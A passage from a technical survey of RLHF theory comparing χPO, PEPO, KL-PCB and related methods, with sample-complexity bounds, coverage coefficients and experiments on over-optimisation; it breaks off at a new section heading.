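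The experiments compare χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as judge. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the win rates were almost equal, at 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they fell to 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With β = 0.005 and one pass, the win rates were 50.6% for χPO and 14.7% for DPO.

These results show that χPO tolerates long training and a poor choice of β much better. They are weaker evidence about peak quality, since each method's best setting gave nearly the same win rate. The same β imposes a much stronger penalty in χPO, so some of the gap at β = 0.005 reflects how far each policy could move from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues also tuned two extra parameters for χPO, and most of the reported runs replaced the χ² penalty with a milder one that trains more stably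 but has a guarantee with a slower rate.

### Can ordinary RLHF succeed if the data cover only the target?

Song and colleagues conjectured that it cannot, while Wu and colleagues, as the previous section described, proved that it can on the KL-penalised objective.

The four-response example supports the conjecture when performance means reward alone. Huang and colleagues' negative result holds for every α, including zero, where the supervised loss disappears, leaving only DPO. Because the policies come from a bounded reward class, DPO then returns the same policy as two-stage RLHF with perfect optimisation. So ordinary RLHF can perform much worse than a policy that the data cover with a ratio of 2.

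This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result, because the two results have different targets. In the example, the best policy for the penalised objective at β = 0.05 gives y₁ 69% of the time and has a density ratio of about 13,800. The data do not cover that policy well, and 10,000 comparisons are too few to learn it. The conjecture is therefore false for the penalised objective at a fixed β, but true if the learner only has to match the reward of every well-covered policy.

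### PEPO: pessimism without knowing who generated the data

The guarantee for χPO requires π_ref to have generated the responses, but developers often train on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available. With such data, a penalty based on π/π_ref measures distance from π_ref rather than from the distribution that generated the responses. The supervised loss has a similar problem, because its guarantee needs a known policy that the data cover well.

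Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, estimate the uncertainty from disagreement between models instead. Their method, pessimistic ensemble based preference optimization (PEPO), splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The modification shifts the logistic function so that a given win rate implies a smaller gap in reward. Each policy π_ℓ implies a reward, and PEPO scores every response by the lowest of the L rewards. The best policy for this score has a simple form:

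π_out(y|x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x)·e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)),

where ζ_ℓ(x) puts the rewards from different policies on a common scale. A response gets a high probability only if all the policies favour it. If the data contain many comparisons with a response, the policies will roughly agree about it. If the data contain few, at least one policy is likely to underrate it.

In the proof, the chance that all L policies overrate one response relative to another is at most e^(−2L/7). With enough policies, the lowest reward is therefore a cautious estimate for every response at once, and the second term of the error vanishes as before. With π_data denoting the unknown source of the responses, Barla and colleagues bound the loss on the KL-penalised objective by a quantity of order

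√(C*·e^R·|X|·|A|² / n),

leaving out logarithmic factors. R is the reward range, |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and C* is the average of π*/π_data over responses from the target. The learner needs to know neither π_data nor C*. For large β there is a second bound that falls as 1/n but uses the maximum ratio.

This result is limited to the tabular setting, where the learner infers nothing about one prompt or response from another. For responses of 100 tokens, |A|² is about 10^940. The theorem also needs L to be at least 3.5·log(|X|·|A|²/δ), or about 7,600 policies for a single prompt, whereas the experiments used two to four. With three policies, the bound e^(−2L/7) still allows a 42% chance of error for each pair. Barla and colleagues describe extending the result beyond tables, with π_data still unknown, as the most important open question.

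One step of the proof also looks incomplete because it assumes that each policy matches the observed win rate of every pair, after the shift. A policy over three responses has only two free log-ratios, so in general it cannot match the win rates of all three pairs.

Even in the tabular setting, PEPO has a better bound than χPO only in some cases. When π_ref generated the data, χPO without knowledge of C* needs a number of comparisons proportional to (C*)²·|X|·|A|, while PEPO needs C*·|X|·|A|², up to factors that depend on the reward range. PEPO therefore needs fewer comparisons only if C* exceeds the number of responses, |A|. Its main advantage is that it still has a guarantee when another model generated the data.

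Barla and colleagues show why this matters in a small simulation with three responses, where the data contain the best one 93% of the time. When π_ref matched the data, both PEPO and χPO outperformed DPO. In a second test, π_ref gave the best response only 0.025% of the time and a worse one 99.95% of the time. χPO treated the best response as highly uncertain, although the data contained plenty of comparisons with it, and chose a worse one. PEPO still found the best response.

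For language models, they trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each model's answers beat those of the initial model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as judge:

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points reflect only variation between prompts, because each method had a single training run. The table uses each method's best epoch, so it compares peak quality, not resistance to over-optimisation. Separate training curves show that DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's, using three policies for Llama and two for the 7B models, rose and levelled off. Choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss still gave a worse model than the best one available.

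It is less clear that pessimism caused the improvement. Each policy in the ensemble sees only a fraction of the data, so it makes fewer updates per epoch than DPO does, which by itself would delay over-optimisation. Combining several models can also improve answers without pessimism. Barla and colleagues tried scoring each response by its average probability across the policies minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In their theory, the multiple should be √(L − 1) for L policies, or 1.4 for three, but 0.1 worked better, which is close to plain averaging.

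The version of PEPO in the table also differs from the one in the theorem. Sampling from π_out exactly means drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. As training went on, the policies agreed less and the acceptance rate fell towards zero, so evaluating one model took about 80 hours on a single GPU. The reported results come from taking the minimum over the policies at each token, which reduced the time to about an hour and a quarter. The policies share one base model and differ only in small adapters, so the ensemble needs little extra memory. But PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so it is suitable only for the last stage of training.

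## Learning from fixed data: why coverage multiplies the sample size

Until 2024, analyses of offline RLHF led to a sample size of order C_glo²/ε², even when the objective included a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues retrace the argument in their 2024 paper. Like the proof for DPO, it applies a change of measure to the reward errors under the target policy π* and the learned policy π̂, which gives

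J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2C_glo·√(E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²]).

When the squared error is of order 1/n, reducing the loss to ε takes about C_glo²/ε² labels. In this section, J and ε include the penalty.

This argument bounds the two errors separately, although they enter with opposite signs and nearly cancel when π̂ is close to π*. The penalty keeps the two policies close when the reward error is small compared with β. Using this fact in the proof gives a much better rate.

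### Curvature and the 1/ε rate

The first section showed that the penalised objective equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*), so the loss of the learned policy is exactly β·KL(π̂‖π*). Let e = r̂ − r* be the reward error, and let π_t be the best policy for the reward r* + t·e. As t goes from 0 to 1, π_t moves from π* to π̂. Differentiating the loss along this path gives

d/dt [J(π*) − J(π_t)] = (t/β)·Var_t(e),

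where Var_t is the variance over responses from π_t, averaged over prompts. The slope is zero at t = 0, so a small error in the reward costs nothing to first order. By the mean value theorem, the loss at t = 1 equals the slope at some t in between. Since t is at most 1 and a variance is at most an average square,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β)·E_t[(r̂ − r*)²],

with the average over responses from that intermediate policy. This is the curvature lemma that Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024.

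For example, suppose that π* chooses A and B half the time each, β = 0.1, and the reward model overrates B by 0.1. The learned policy then chooses B 73% of the time and loses 0.011. Halving the reward error reduces the loss to 0.0030, almost four times smaller. Since the reward error shrinks as 1/√n, the loss shrinks as 1/n.

A coverage coefficient is still necessary, because the lemma averages the error over the intermediate policy and the data come from π_ref. With density ratios, the squared error grows by a factor of at most C_glo, and the sample size becomes C_glo/(βε). If C_glo = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 100,000, while the older bound is 100 million. With feature-based coverage, the sample size is of order D²·log N/(βε), where N is the number of candidate reward functions. (For an infinite class, N is the number of functions it takes to approximate every member closely.)

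The faster rate helps only when ε is below β. Zhao and colleagues also show that every algorithm, even one that chooses which responses to have rated, needs at least about log N·min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) ratings on some problem. With comparisons instead of ratings, their upper bounds gain a factor of order e^B, where B is the range of the rewards. The logistic curve is nearly flat for large reward gaps, so a label for such a pair carries little information about the size of the gap.

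### KL-PCB

Nobody knows the intermediate policy in advance, which is why the 2024 bound needs D², the worst case over all responses. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues remove this requirement with pessimism. Their algorithm, KL-PCB (short for KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits), has three steps:

1. Fit a reward r̄ to n rated responses from π_ref by least squares.
2. Subtract b·D(x,y) from the estimate for each response, where D(x,y) is the square root of that response's feature-based coefficient and b² is about 43·log(2N/δ)/n.
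3. Return the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r̲/β), where r̲ is the reduced estimate.

With probability at least 1 − δ, r̲ is no higher than the true reward for any response. The error Δ = r̲ − r* is then never positive, and this simplifies the lemma. Along the path from π* to π̂, the average of Δ² changes at the rate

d/dt E_t[Δ²] = (1/β)·Cov_t(Δ², Δ) ≤ 0.

The covariance cannot be positive because Δ² is largest where Δ is most negative. Put differently, the path takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest at the start of the path, where the policy is π*, and

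J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β)·E_π*[(r̲ − r*)²].

Earlier pessimistic analyses also ended with an average over π*, but of the error itself instead of its square, so their rate was still 1/ε². Here the error on a response is at most 2b·D(x,y), so the loss is at most 4b²·D*²/β, where D*² is the average of D²(x,y) over responses from π*. Reaching ε takes a number of ratings of order

D*²·log N/(βε).

The constants are large enough that, with a million candidate rewards, D*² = 20, β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about six million ratings. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement scales than for planning a dataset. The paper extends the method to comparisons by replacing least squares with maximum likelihood and D² with its centred version.

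### Why the factor is unavoidable

Could a better algorithm pay for coverage only once, instead of paying for it again with every gain in accuracy? Not with fixed data, in the worst case. For β below about 0.36 and any C* between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), Zhao and colleagues construct problems with single-policy coverage of at most C* on which every algorithm needs at least about

C*·log N·min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

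ratings when ε is small enough. An earlier lower bound by other researchers had shown that at least C* samples are necessary, but that left open whether coverage could be a separate, one-off cost.

The construction has S equally likely prompts, each with a common response and a rare one. The reference policy gives the rare response with probability 1/C. The rare response's reward is higher than the common one's by β·log(C − 1), plus or minus a small amount δ, with the sign varying from prompt to prompt. If δ were zero, the best policy would give each response half the time. The learner has to find the sign for each prompt, and can do so only from ratings of the rare responses.

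For a single prompt with C = 100, β = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, a learner that ignores the sign and gives each response half the time loses about δ²/(8β) = 0.001. If ratings are 0 or 1 and average about one half, identifying the sign correctly 95% of the time takes about 1,700 ratings of the rare response. Only one rating in 100 concerns that response, so the learner needs about 170,000 in total. If π_ref gave the rare response half the time, 3,400 would be enough. Halving the acceptable loss requires detecting a δ that is smaller by a factor of √2, which takes twice as many ratings of the rare response, so the learner needs another 170,000 overall.

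So the total number of ratings the learner needs is the number of informative ratings required for the desired accuracy, multiplied by the number of ratings it takes to get one informative rating, which depends on coverage. For coverage to add a fixed number of ratings instead of multiplying the total, the share of informative ratings would have to rise as the learner improved, but that share never changes in a fixed dataset.

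The lower bound applies to only some problems with a large C*. The hard problems it covers have rare responses whose rewards the learner cannot infer from anything else. In an earlier example, the reward of a rare response was the sum of two well-measured rewards, so D*² was about 3 although C* was 500. KL-PCB therefore needs far fewer ratings in that example than the lower bound would require if it applied.

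Simulations by Zhao and colleagues fit this account fairly well. On two-response problems from the proof, the loss fell roughly as 1/n. With 100 responses described by 20 features, reference policies with worse coverage had higher losses at every sample size. In a third test, the prompts were images of handwritten digits and the responses were the ten digits. A reference policy that chose zero too often did worse with little data, but the gap vanished as the data grew. A constant multiplicative effect would have left a constant gap on the plot's logarithmic axes, so coverage mattered less here than in the worst case.

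### Both regimes for unrelated responses

The upper bound for KL-PCB contains D*² and the lower bound contains C*, so they do not match. Even in the construction above, where D*² is about SC/2 and log N is proportional to S, the upper bound grows as S²C while the lower bound grows as SC.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed this gap in May 2026 for S prompts with A unrelated responses each. Their version of KL-PCB averages the ratings of each response separately and subtracts a penalty proportional to one over the root of the number of ratings. A response to prompt x receives about n·ρ(x)·π_ref(y|x) ratings, so its squared error is about the inverse of that number. Averaging over prompts and over responses from π* gives

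Σ ρ(x)·π*(y|x) / (n·ρ(x)·π_ref(y|x)) = (1/n)·Σ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ SAC*/n.

The curvature argument then shows that the loss is at most of order SAC*/(βn). An argument that ignores curvature gives a bound of order √(SAC*/n). Both bounds equal β when n = SAC*/β², and the first is smaller for larger n. Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both regimes, up to logarithmic factors.

Two numerical examples show the difference, leaving out constants and logarithms. Both have 10 prompts, 100 responses per prompt and C* = 10, so SAC* = 10,000.

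With strong regularisation (β = 0.1), the faster rate takes over at a million ratings. Ten million ratings give a loss of about 0.01, and 100 million give 0.001. At the slower rate, the same tenfold increase in data would have reduced the loss only by a factor of 3.2.

When regularisation is weak (β = 0.0005), the loss is about 0.14 with 500,000 ratings and 0.07 with two million, so halving the loss takes four times as much data. The strong-regularisation formula would give a loss of 10 for two million ratings, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. β is this small because the constants in the proof of the lower bound are large. Going by the formulas alone, a β of 0.01 would also fall in this regime.

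The rate with a KL penalty has a factor A that the known rate without a penalty, √(SC*/n), does not, but C* refers to a different policy in each case. Suppose that π_ref is uniform and a third of the responses are equally good and better than the rest. Without a penalty, the target can be a policy that always gives one of the good responses, so C* = A. The KL penalty spreads the target over all the good responses, even when β is tiny, and C* falls to 3. Both formulas then give a loss of order √(SA/n).

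With strong regularisation, the factor A has another source. The policy has to give every response roughly the right probability, so errors on many responses add up. In the hard problems for this regime, about half of all responses have uncertain rewards, and with too little data the learner gets a constant fraction of them wrong.

Like the guarantee for PEPO, the result covers only learners that infer nothing about one response from another, so it does not give a practical sample size for language models. Ji and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds hold for linear rewards or more general classes.

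### How the penalty sets the price of coverage

Other penalties lead to different coverage costs, and a single formula explains most of the differences. Consider a penalty of the form β·E_ref[f(w)], where w = π/π_ref and f is a convex function. If the reward of a response rises slightly, its probability rises in proportion to

π_ref/(β·f″(w)),

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The loss from small reward errors is, up to a constant, at most the sum of the squared errors with these same weights.

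- For the χ² penalty, f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 and f″ = 1, so the weights are π_ref/β.
- For the usual KL penalty, f(w) = w·log w and f″ = 1/w, so they are π/β.
- For the forward KL penalty, f(w) = −log w and f″ = 1/w², so they are π²/(β·π_ref).

Under the χ² penalty, the loss therefore weights errors exactly as the data does, so no change of measure is needed. Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever f is strongly convex, with f″ at least α everywhere, about log N/(αβε) ratings are enough. This bound contains no coverage coefficient and has a matching lower bound, and the method needs no pessimism. In their simulations, reference policies with different coverage gave almost the same loss once the sample was large.

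However, the target policy changes with the penalty. In the example with C = 100 and β = 0.05, setting δ = 0 makes the rare response's reward about 0.23 higher than the common one's. The best policy gives the rare response 50% of the time under the KL penalty but only 5.6% of the time under the χ² penalty, so learning the χ² policy requires less information about that response. Raising its share to 50% under the χ² penalty would require a β about eleven times smaller, and the sample size is proportional to 1/β. A developer who wants the policy to use rare, good responses therefore still needs more data when coverage is poor, because β must be smaller.

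Forward KL has the opposite effect. In the same example, the best policy under this penalty gives the rare response 79% of the time. The function −log w flattens as w grows, so the result for strongly convex penalties does not apply, and the best earlier bound grew as 1/ε². Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first sample-size bounds that grow as 1/ε. These are of order (C*)²·SA/(βε) for unrelated responses and C*·D*²·log N/(βε) for general reward classes. The extra factor of C* comes from the weight π²/π_ref, which contains one more density ratio than the weight for the usual KL penalty.

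The proof for KL-PCB does not work here, because the average error no longer has to decrease along the path from π* to π̂. The new proof still uses pessimism but compares the two policies directly. It is unknown whether (C*)² is necessary. The lower bound is of order SA/(βε), but the hard problems used to prove it all have a uniform π_ref and therefore good coverage.

### Dropping pessimism

Pessimism requires an estimate of uncertainty for every response, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Wu and colleagues use the fitted reward as it is, an approach they call greedy sampling. Their analysis relies on the limit that bounded rewards place on density ratios, which is e^(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. The limit also applies to the intermediate policy in the curvature lemma, so the squared error under that policy is at most e^(1/β) times the error on the data. The number of labels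 is then of order

e^(1/β)·log N/(βε).

The rate in ε is as good as that of KL-PCB, but the exponential factor is about 490 million at β = 0.05.

This factor may overstate how much worse the greedy method does. If the reward error is below β on every response, no intermediate policy gives any response more than e², or about 7.4, times as often as π* does. The lemma then bounds the loss by a constant times C*·E_ref[e²]/β, without the exponential. Getting the error below β everywhere takes about D²·log N/β² ratings, regardless of ε. With D² = 20 and β = 0.05, D²/β² is 8,000, far below 490 million. So with few features, the greedy method can eventually do about as well as a pessimistic one, although C* still multiplies the part of the sample size that grows with 1/ε. With unrelated responses, D² is so large that this argument does not help.

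Wu and colleagues also study an online version. In each round, a rater compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref, and the learner refits the model to all the labels so far. The learner is greedy, meaning it adds no bonus for uncertain responses. The total loss over T rounds is of order e^(1/β)·d·log(N·T), where d, the eluder dimension, measures how often a new comparison can still be hard to predict from the earlier ones. Without a KL penalty, the total loss must grow as √T in the worst case. In simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods that correct for uncertainty.

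The results also hold for general preferences, which can be cyclic, with performance measured against the strongest opponent. In Wu and colleagues' game, the KL penalty applies to both players, so the opponent's density ratios are also at most e^(1/β). This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' proof that covering one policy is not enough when preferences are cyclic, because their proof concerns play without a KL penalty, where the strongest opponent may use responses that the data hardly contain.

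### Problems with several steps

When each action affects later states, errors can build up from step to step. Hao, Jiang and Qiu analysed Q-learning on fixed data in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (October 2026). Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action and updates the estimate one observation at a time. For S states, A actions and H steps, the pessimistic version needs about H⁷·SAC*/(βε) samples, where C* is the ratio of occupancies from the second section. The data may come from a policy other than π_ref, as long as they cover the target.

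Without pessimism, Hao and colleagues' bound still grows as 1/ε, but it gains an extra factor of H and a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β). With H = 10 steps and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 6 × 10⁴⁷. By these guarantees, dropping pessimism is much riskier than in the one-step case, although nobody has shown that the exponential is necessary.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, November 2026) gives some idea of how much of this sample requirement comes from having fixed data. It considers a learner that knows the rewards and can request a sample of what follows any action in any state. The learner needs about SA·H³/(ε·max(ε, β)) samples, where H is the effective number of steps in a problem where later rewards count for less. No method can do better over a wide range of ε. The bound contains no coverage coefficient and holds even if π_ref hardly ever takes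 some actions. It has the same two regimes as the one-step problem. In a simulation with H = 40 and n samples, the loss fell as 1/√n until it was comparable to β, and as 1/n after that.

The table lists the main bounds, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. All are upper bounds except the one in the row for every method, and three of the upper bounds have matching lower bounds. The expression 1/(ε·max(ε, β)) equals 1/(βε) when ε is below β and 1/ε² otherwise.

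| Penalty and method | Samples for a loss of ε | Source |
|---|---|---|
| KL, older analysis | C_glo²/ε² | retraced by Zhao and colleagues, 2024 |
| KL, no pessimism | D²·log N/(βε) | Zhao and colleagues, 2024 |
| KL, pessimistic (KL-PCB) | D*²·log N/(βε) | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 |
| KL, every method, worst case | at least C*·log N/(ε·max(ε, β)) | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 |
| KL, unrelated responses (matching lower bound) | SAC*/(ε·max(ε, β)) | Ji and colleagues |
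| KL, greedy | e^(1/β)·log N/(βε) | Wu and colleagues |
| Strongly convex f (matching lower bound) | log N/(αβε) | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 |
| Forward KL, pessimistic | C*·D*²·log N/(βε) | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
| KL, H steps, fixed data, pessimistic | H⁷·SAC*/(βε) | Hao and colleagues |
| KL, H steps, free choice of samples (matching lower bound) | SA·H³/(ε·max(ε, β)) | Liu |

The 1/ε rate applies only if the developer's goal is the penalised optimum itself. Liu points out that with a uniform π_ref, the penalised optimum can fall short of the best possible reward by up to βH·log A. A developer who uses the penalty only to reach high reward must therefore choose β below about ε/(H·log A), which is 0.0014 for one step, 1,000 responses and ε = 0.01. Since β is then smaller than ε, the sample size grows as 1/ε² again.

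## Learning with fresh samples: when coverage is only an added cost

With a fixed dataset, the coverage coefficient multiplies the number of labels needed because the share of informative labels never changes. New labels can raise that share if they come from a policy that produces rare but important responses more often. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that a rough estimate of the reward is enough to find such a policy.

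In this section, fresh samples are new responses with new labels, and ε includes the KL penalty unless stated otherwise.

### Two batches of labels

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw m responses from π_ref, have people rate them, and fit a reward r̂₀ by least squares.
2. Form the intermediate policy π₀, proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂₀/β), draw n responses from it, and have people rate those too.
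3. Fit a reward r̂ to all m + n ratings and return the policy π̂ proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β).

The first batch must bring the reward error below β on every response. By the definition of feature-based coverage, the squared error on any response is at most D² times the average squared error on the data. With N candidate reward functions and m samples, that average is of order (log N)/m. So m needs to be about D²·(log N)/β², which does not depend on ε.

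Errors of this size cannot separate the policies very much. If two rewards are both within β of the truth, they differ by at most 2β on any response, so exp(r/β) changes by a factor of at most e². The normalising constant changes by at most e² as well, so no response is more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under one policy as under the other. This holds for π₀ and the intermediate policy in the curvature lemma, which bounds the loss by an average squared error divided by β. Therefore

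J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (e⁴/β)·E_π₀[(r̂ − r*)²].

The learner has n ratings of responses from π₀, so the average on the right is of order log N/n, and n needs to be about log N/(βε). The total is

D²·log N/β² + log N/(βε).

Coverage is now an added cost, because D² does not appear in the term that grows as ε shrinks.

The last step uses both batches because a reward fitted only to the second could be badly wrong on responses that π₀ rarely gives, and the final policy could then move towards those responses. The first batch keeps these errors below β.

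For comparisons, the algorithm draws both responses in a pair from the same policy, π_ref in the first batch and π₀ in the second. Both batch sizes grow by the same factor e^B as the fixed-data bounds. If π₀ nearly always gives the same response, most pairs in the second batch are uninformative, as in the first section's example with responses A and B. But the loss is then also insensitive to the reward errors these pairs leave undetected, because it depends on the variance of the reward error under policies close to π₀, which comparisons between two responses from π₀ measure.

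### When the second batch pays off

The table compares this number of samples with D²/(βε), the number needed when coverage is a multiplicative factor, for β = 0.1 and D² = 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| ε | First batch | Second batch | Total | Coverage multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

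Setting the two formulas equal shows that the two-stage method needs fewer labels than the fixed dataset only when ε is below β(1 − 1/D²), which is practically the same as ε < β. When ε is larger than β, the first batch alone needs more labels than the whole fixed dataset would, because it estimates the reward more precisely than the goal requires.

Liu's bounds for problems with many steps change regime at the same threshold. Liu also shows that a very strong penalty makes data unnecessary. In the one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, π_ref is within 1/(8β) of the best policy without any labelled data. With β = 1, that gap is at most 0.125, so labels are useful only for ε below 0.125.

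The omitted constants also matter. In the proof, the size of the second batch has a factor of e⁴, about 55, where a fixed-data bound would have D². With D² = 100, this reduces the ε-dependent term by a factor of less than two. Making the first batch 16 times as large would bring the errors below β/4 and reduce the factor from e⁴ to e. With a million candidate rewards and ε = 0.01, the published constants give more than 20 million labels in the first batch and more than 40 million in the second. The additive form is therefore most valuable when D² is in the thousands or higher.

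Zhao and colleagues ran a small simulation with five responses and prompts represented by ten numbers. Splitting the comparisons equally between π_ref and the intermediate policy led to a much smaller loss than drawing all of them from π_ref. Because π_ref was uniform over the five responses, no density ratio could exceed 5. The simulation therefore shows that resampling can help even when coverage is good, but it does not test poor coverage.

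The method has the practical advantage of updating the policy only once between batches of labels. Zhao and colleagues note that the iterative approach of Xiong and colleagues could need a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible responses.

### A global condition and an open question

The coefficient D² covers every response that π_ref can produce, so a single response with unusual features can make it very large, even if no reasonable policy would produce that response. In this sense, the additive result rests on a global condition. Under local KL-ball coverage, Zhao and colleagues prove only a bound of order C_loc·log N/(βε), where the coverage coefficient C_loc still multiplies log N/(βε). They leave open whether an additive bound is possible with C_loc or with the global density ratio C_glo.

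A density ratio controls average errors, but the argument for the intermediate policy requires a small error on every response.

In the 2024 paper, C_GL stands for the largest density ratio, but the theorem on the two-stage method has D² rather than C_GL². *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a table that gives the number of samples the method needs as C_GL²/β² + 1/(βε), up to a factor of log N, and calls C_GL the global coverage condition. The table can therefore give the mistaken impression that part of the question is settled.

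A short calculation, which is not in either paper, narrows the question. Take a single prompt and let p be the probability of the rarest response under π_ref. A squared error on one response is at most 1/p times the average squared error, whatever the reward class, so D² is at most 1/p. As an earlier section showed, a KL ball of radius K contains a policy that gives this response with probability K/ln(1/p), or always if K is larger than ln(1/p). It follows that

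D² ≤ C_loc·max(1, ln(1/p)/K).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 1, the extra factor is 14. At β = 0.1, with rewards up to 1, the ball in Zhao and colleagues' theorem has radius 20 and the factor is 1. So for a single prompt, an additive bound with C_loc follows from the bound with D², up to a logarithmic factor. The same reasoning works for many unrelated prompts if the learner treats each as a separate problem. A reward class that shares information between prompts is harder to handle, because the error can then concentrate on a few rare prompts. D² can exceed C_loc by a factor as large as one over a prompt's probability.

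No later work appears to settle that case directly. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study a learner that collects a new label in every round and always samples from the best policy for its current reward estimate. Their bound on the total loss over T rounds is of order

(e^(2/β)/β)·log T·log(N·T),

so an average loss of ε takes about e^(2/β)·log N/(βε) labels, apart from further logarithms. The exponential factor is the largest possible density ratio between two such policies when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It takes the place of a coverage coefficient, still multiplies 1/ε, and is about 4.9 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1.

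As with greedy sampling on fixed data, that factor may matter only until the reward errors fall below β everywhere. In the version of the algorithm that uses comparisons, the errors will eventually fall that far if D² is finite, because every pair includes a response from π_ref. Wang and colleagues do not separate the phases before and after this point, and their bound does not contain D².

### Better policies also have better coverage

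The two-stage method relies on an improved policy being a better source of data. This is a general property of the KL-penalised objective, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove. They measure how well a policy π covers the best policy π* by the average ratio of π* to π over responses from π*. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and π satisfies the usual limit on its ratios to π_ref, then

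E_π*[π*/π] ≤ 1 + κ·(J(π*) − J(π))/β,

where κ is the value of (w − 1)²/(w − 1 − log w) at w = e^(2R/β).

To prove this, let w be the ratio π*/π for a response. The left side minus one equals the average of (w − 1)² over responses from π. The value gap divided by β is KL(π‖π*), which equals the average of w − 1 − log w over the same responses. The quotient (w − 1)²/(w − 1 − log w) increases with w, and w cannot exceed e^(2R/β).

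With R = 1 and β = 1, κ is 9.3, so a policy within 0.01 of the best value has an average ratio of at most 1.09. At β = 0.1, κ is about 4.9 × 10⁸, and the bound for the same value gap is 49 million, too large to be useful. Small reward errors again remove this exponential growth as β shrinks. If π is the best policy for a reward that is within β of the truth on every response, then w is at most e² and κ is 9.3 for any β. At β = 0.1, the bound for the same value gap is then 1.93.

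Without a KL penalty, a good policy can have poor coverage. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0.99. A policy that always gives the second loses only 0.01 but never produces the best response.

One consequence is that an online method leaves behind increasingly good data. The 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues takes the labels that such a method gathered over T rounds and trains a new policy on them with the pessimistic method that adds a supervised loss to DPO. If g is the average value gap of the policies that gathered the data, the loss of the new policy is at most of order

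(1 + κ·g/β)/√T,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the range of the rewards.

For a standard online algorithm, g falls as √(C/T), where C is a coverage coefficient for the whole policy class. The part of the loss that depends on C then falls as 1/T, faster than the rest, and the number of labels needed is about 1/ε² + κ√C/(βε). Coverage affects only the 1/ε term, while the 1/ε² term dominates when ε is small.

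The result also suggests how to choose a policy for collecting data. Among several policies trained on imperfect reward models, the one with the highest estimated value has the best guarantee of covering π*.

### Coverage improvement over many rounds

Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) derive a convergence rate from this idea. They study on-policy DPO with n newly labelled pairs per round and no exploration bonus or pessimism. Their coverage improvement principle states that a large enough batch moves the policy into a region around the target where every policy has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative.

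The proof needs several assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.
- Policies have the form π_θ ∝ π_ref·exp(θᵀφ), with known features φ of length at most 1, and the target π* has this form with parameters of length at most R.
- Responses from π* vary in every direction of feature space, with a variance of at least λ in each. With d features, λ can be at most of order 1/d.
- The coverage coefficient grows regularly with distance from the target. If it does not, a cruder upper bound can take its place.
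- True rewards are bounded, so that βR is about 1.

Their coefficient C(r) is the local one from section 4, for a ball of parameters of radius r around the target. It is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the features vary at most C(r) times as much under π* as under any policy in the ball. Centring the ball on the target matters over repeated rounds, because the ball can then shrink as the learner improves, and C(r) falls to 1. A KL ball around π_ref must be large enough to contain the target, so its coefficient stays large however much the learner knows.

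Let r_k be the distance from the target after k rounds. Kim and colleagues show that, with high probability, the next distance is at most r_{k+1}, where

r_{k+1}² = G·C(r_k)/n.

In Euclidean distance, G is 52·e^(4βR)·d/(λβ²) times a logarithm, as long as r_{k+1} is at most 1/(2β) and at most R.

An example with R = 5 and β = 0.2 shows how quickly the region shrinks. It uses the crude bound C(r) = e^(2r), which makes C(5) about 22,000, and keeps only the factor 1/β² = 25 from G. With 100,000 pairs per round, the distance falls from 5 to 2.35, 0.165, 0.019 and 0.016 over four rounds. The last value is close to 0.0158, the floor for a batch of this size with perfect coverage. The four rounds use 400,000 pairs in total, but if all the pairs came from π_ref, C would stay at 22,000 and the same formula would require about 2.1 billion pairs to reach 0.016.

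The full constants are much larger. With ten features, λ = 0.1 and βR = 1, the omitted part of G is about 280,000 before the logarithm. If true rewards ranged from −3 to 3, the factor e^(4βR) alone would be about 160,000.

### The gap between fixed and on-policy data

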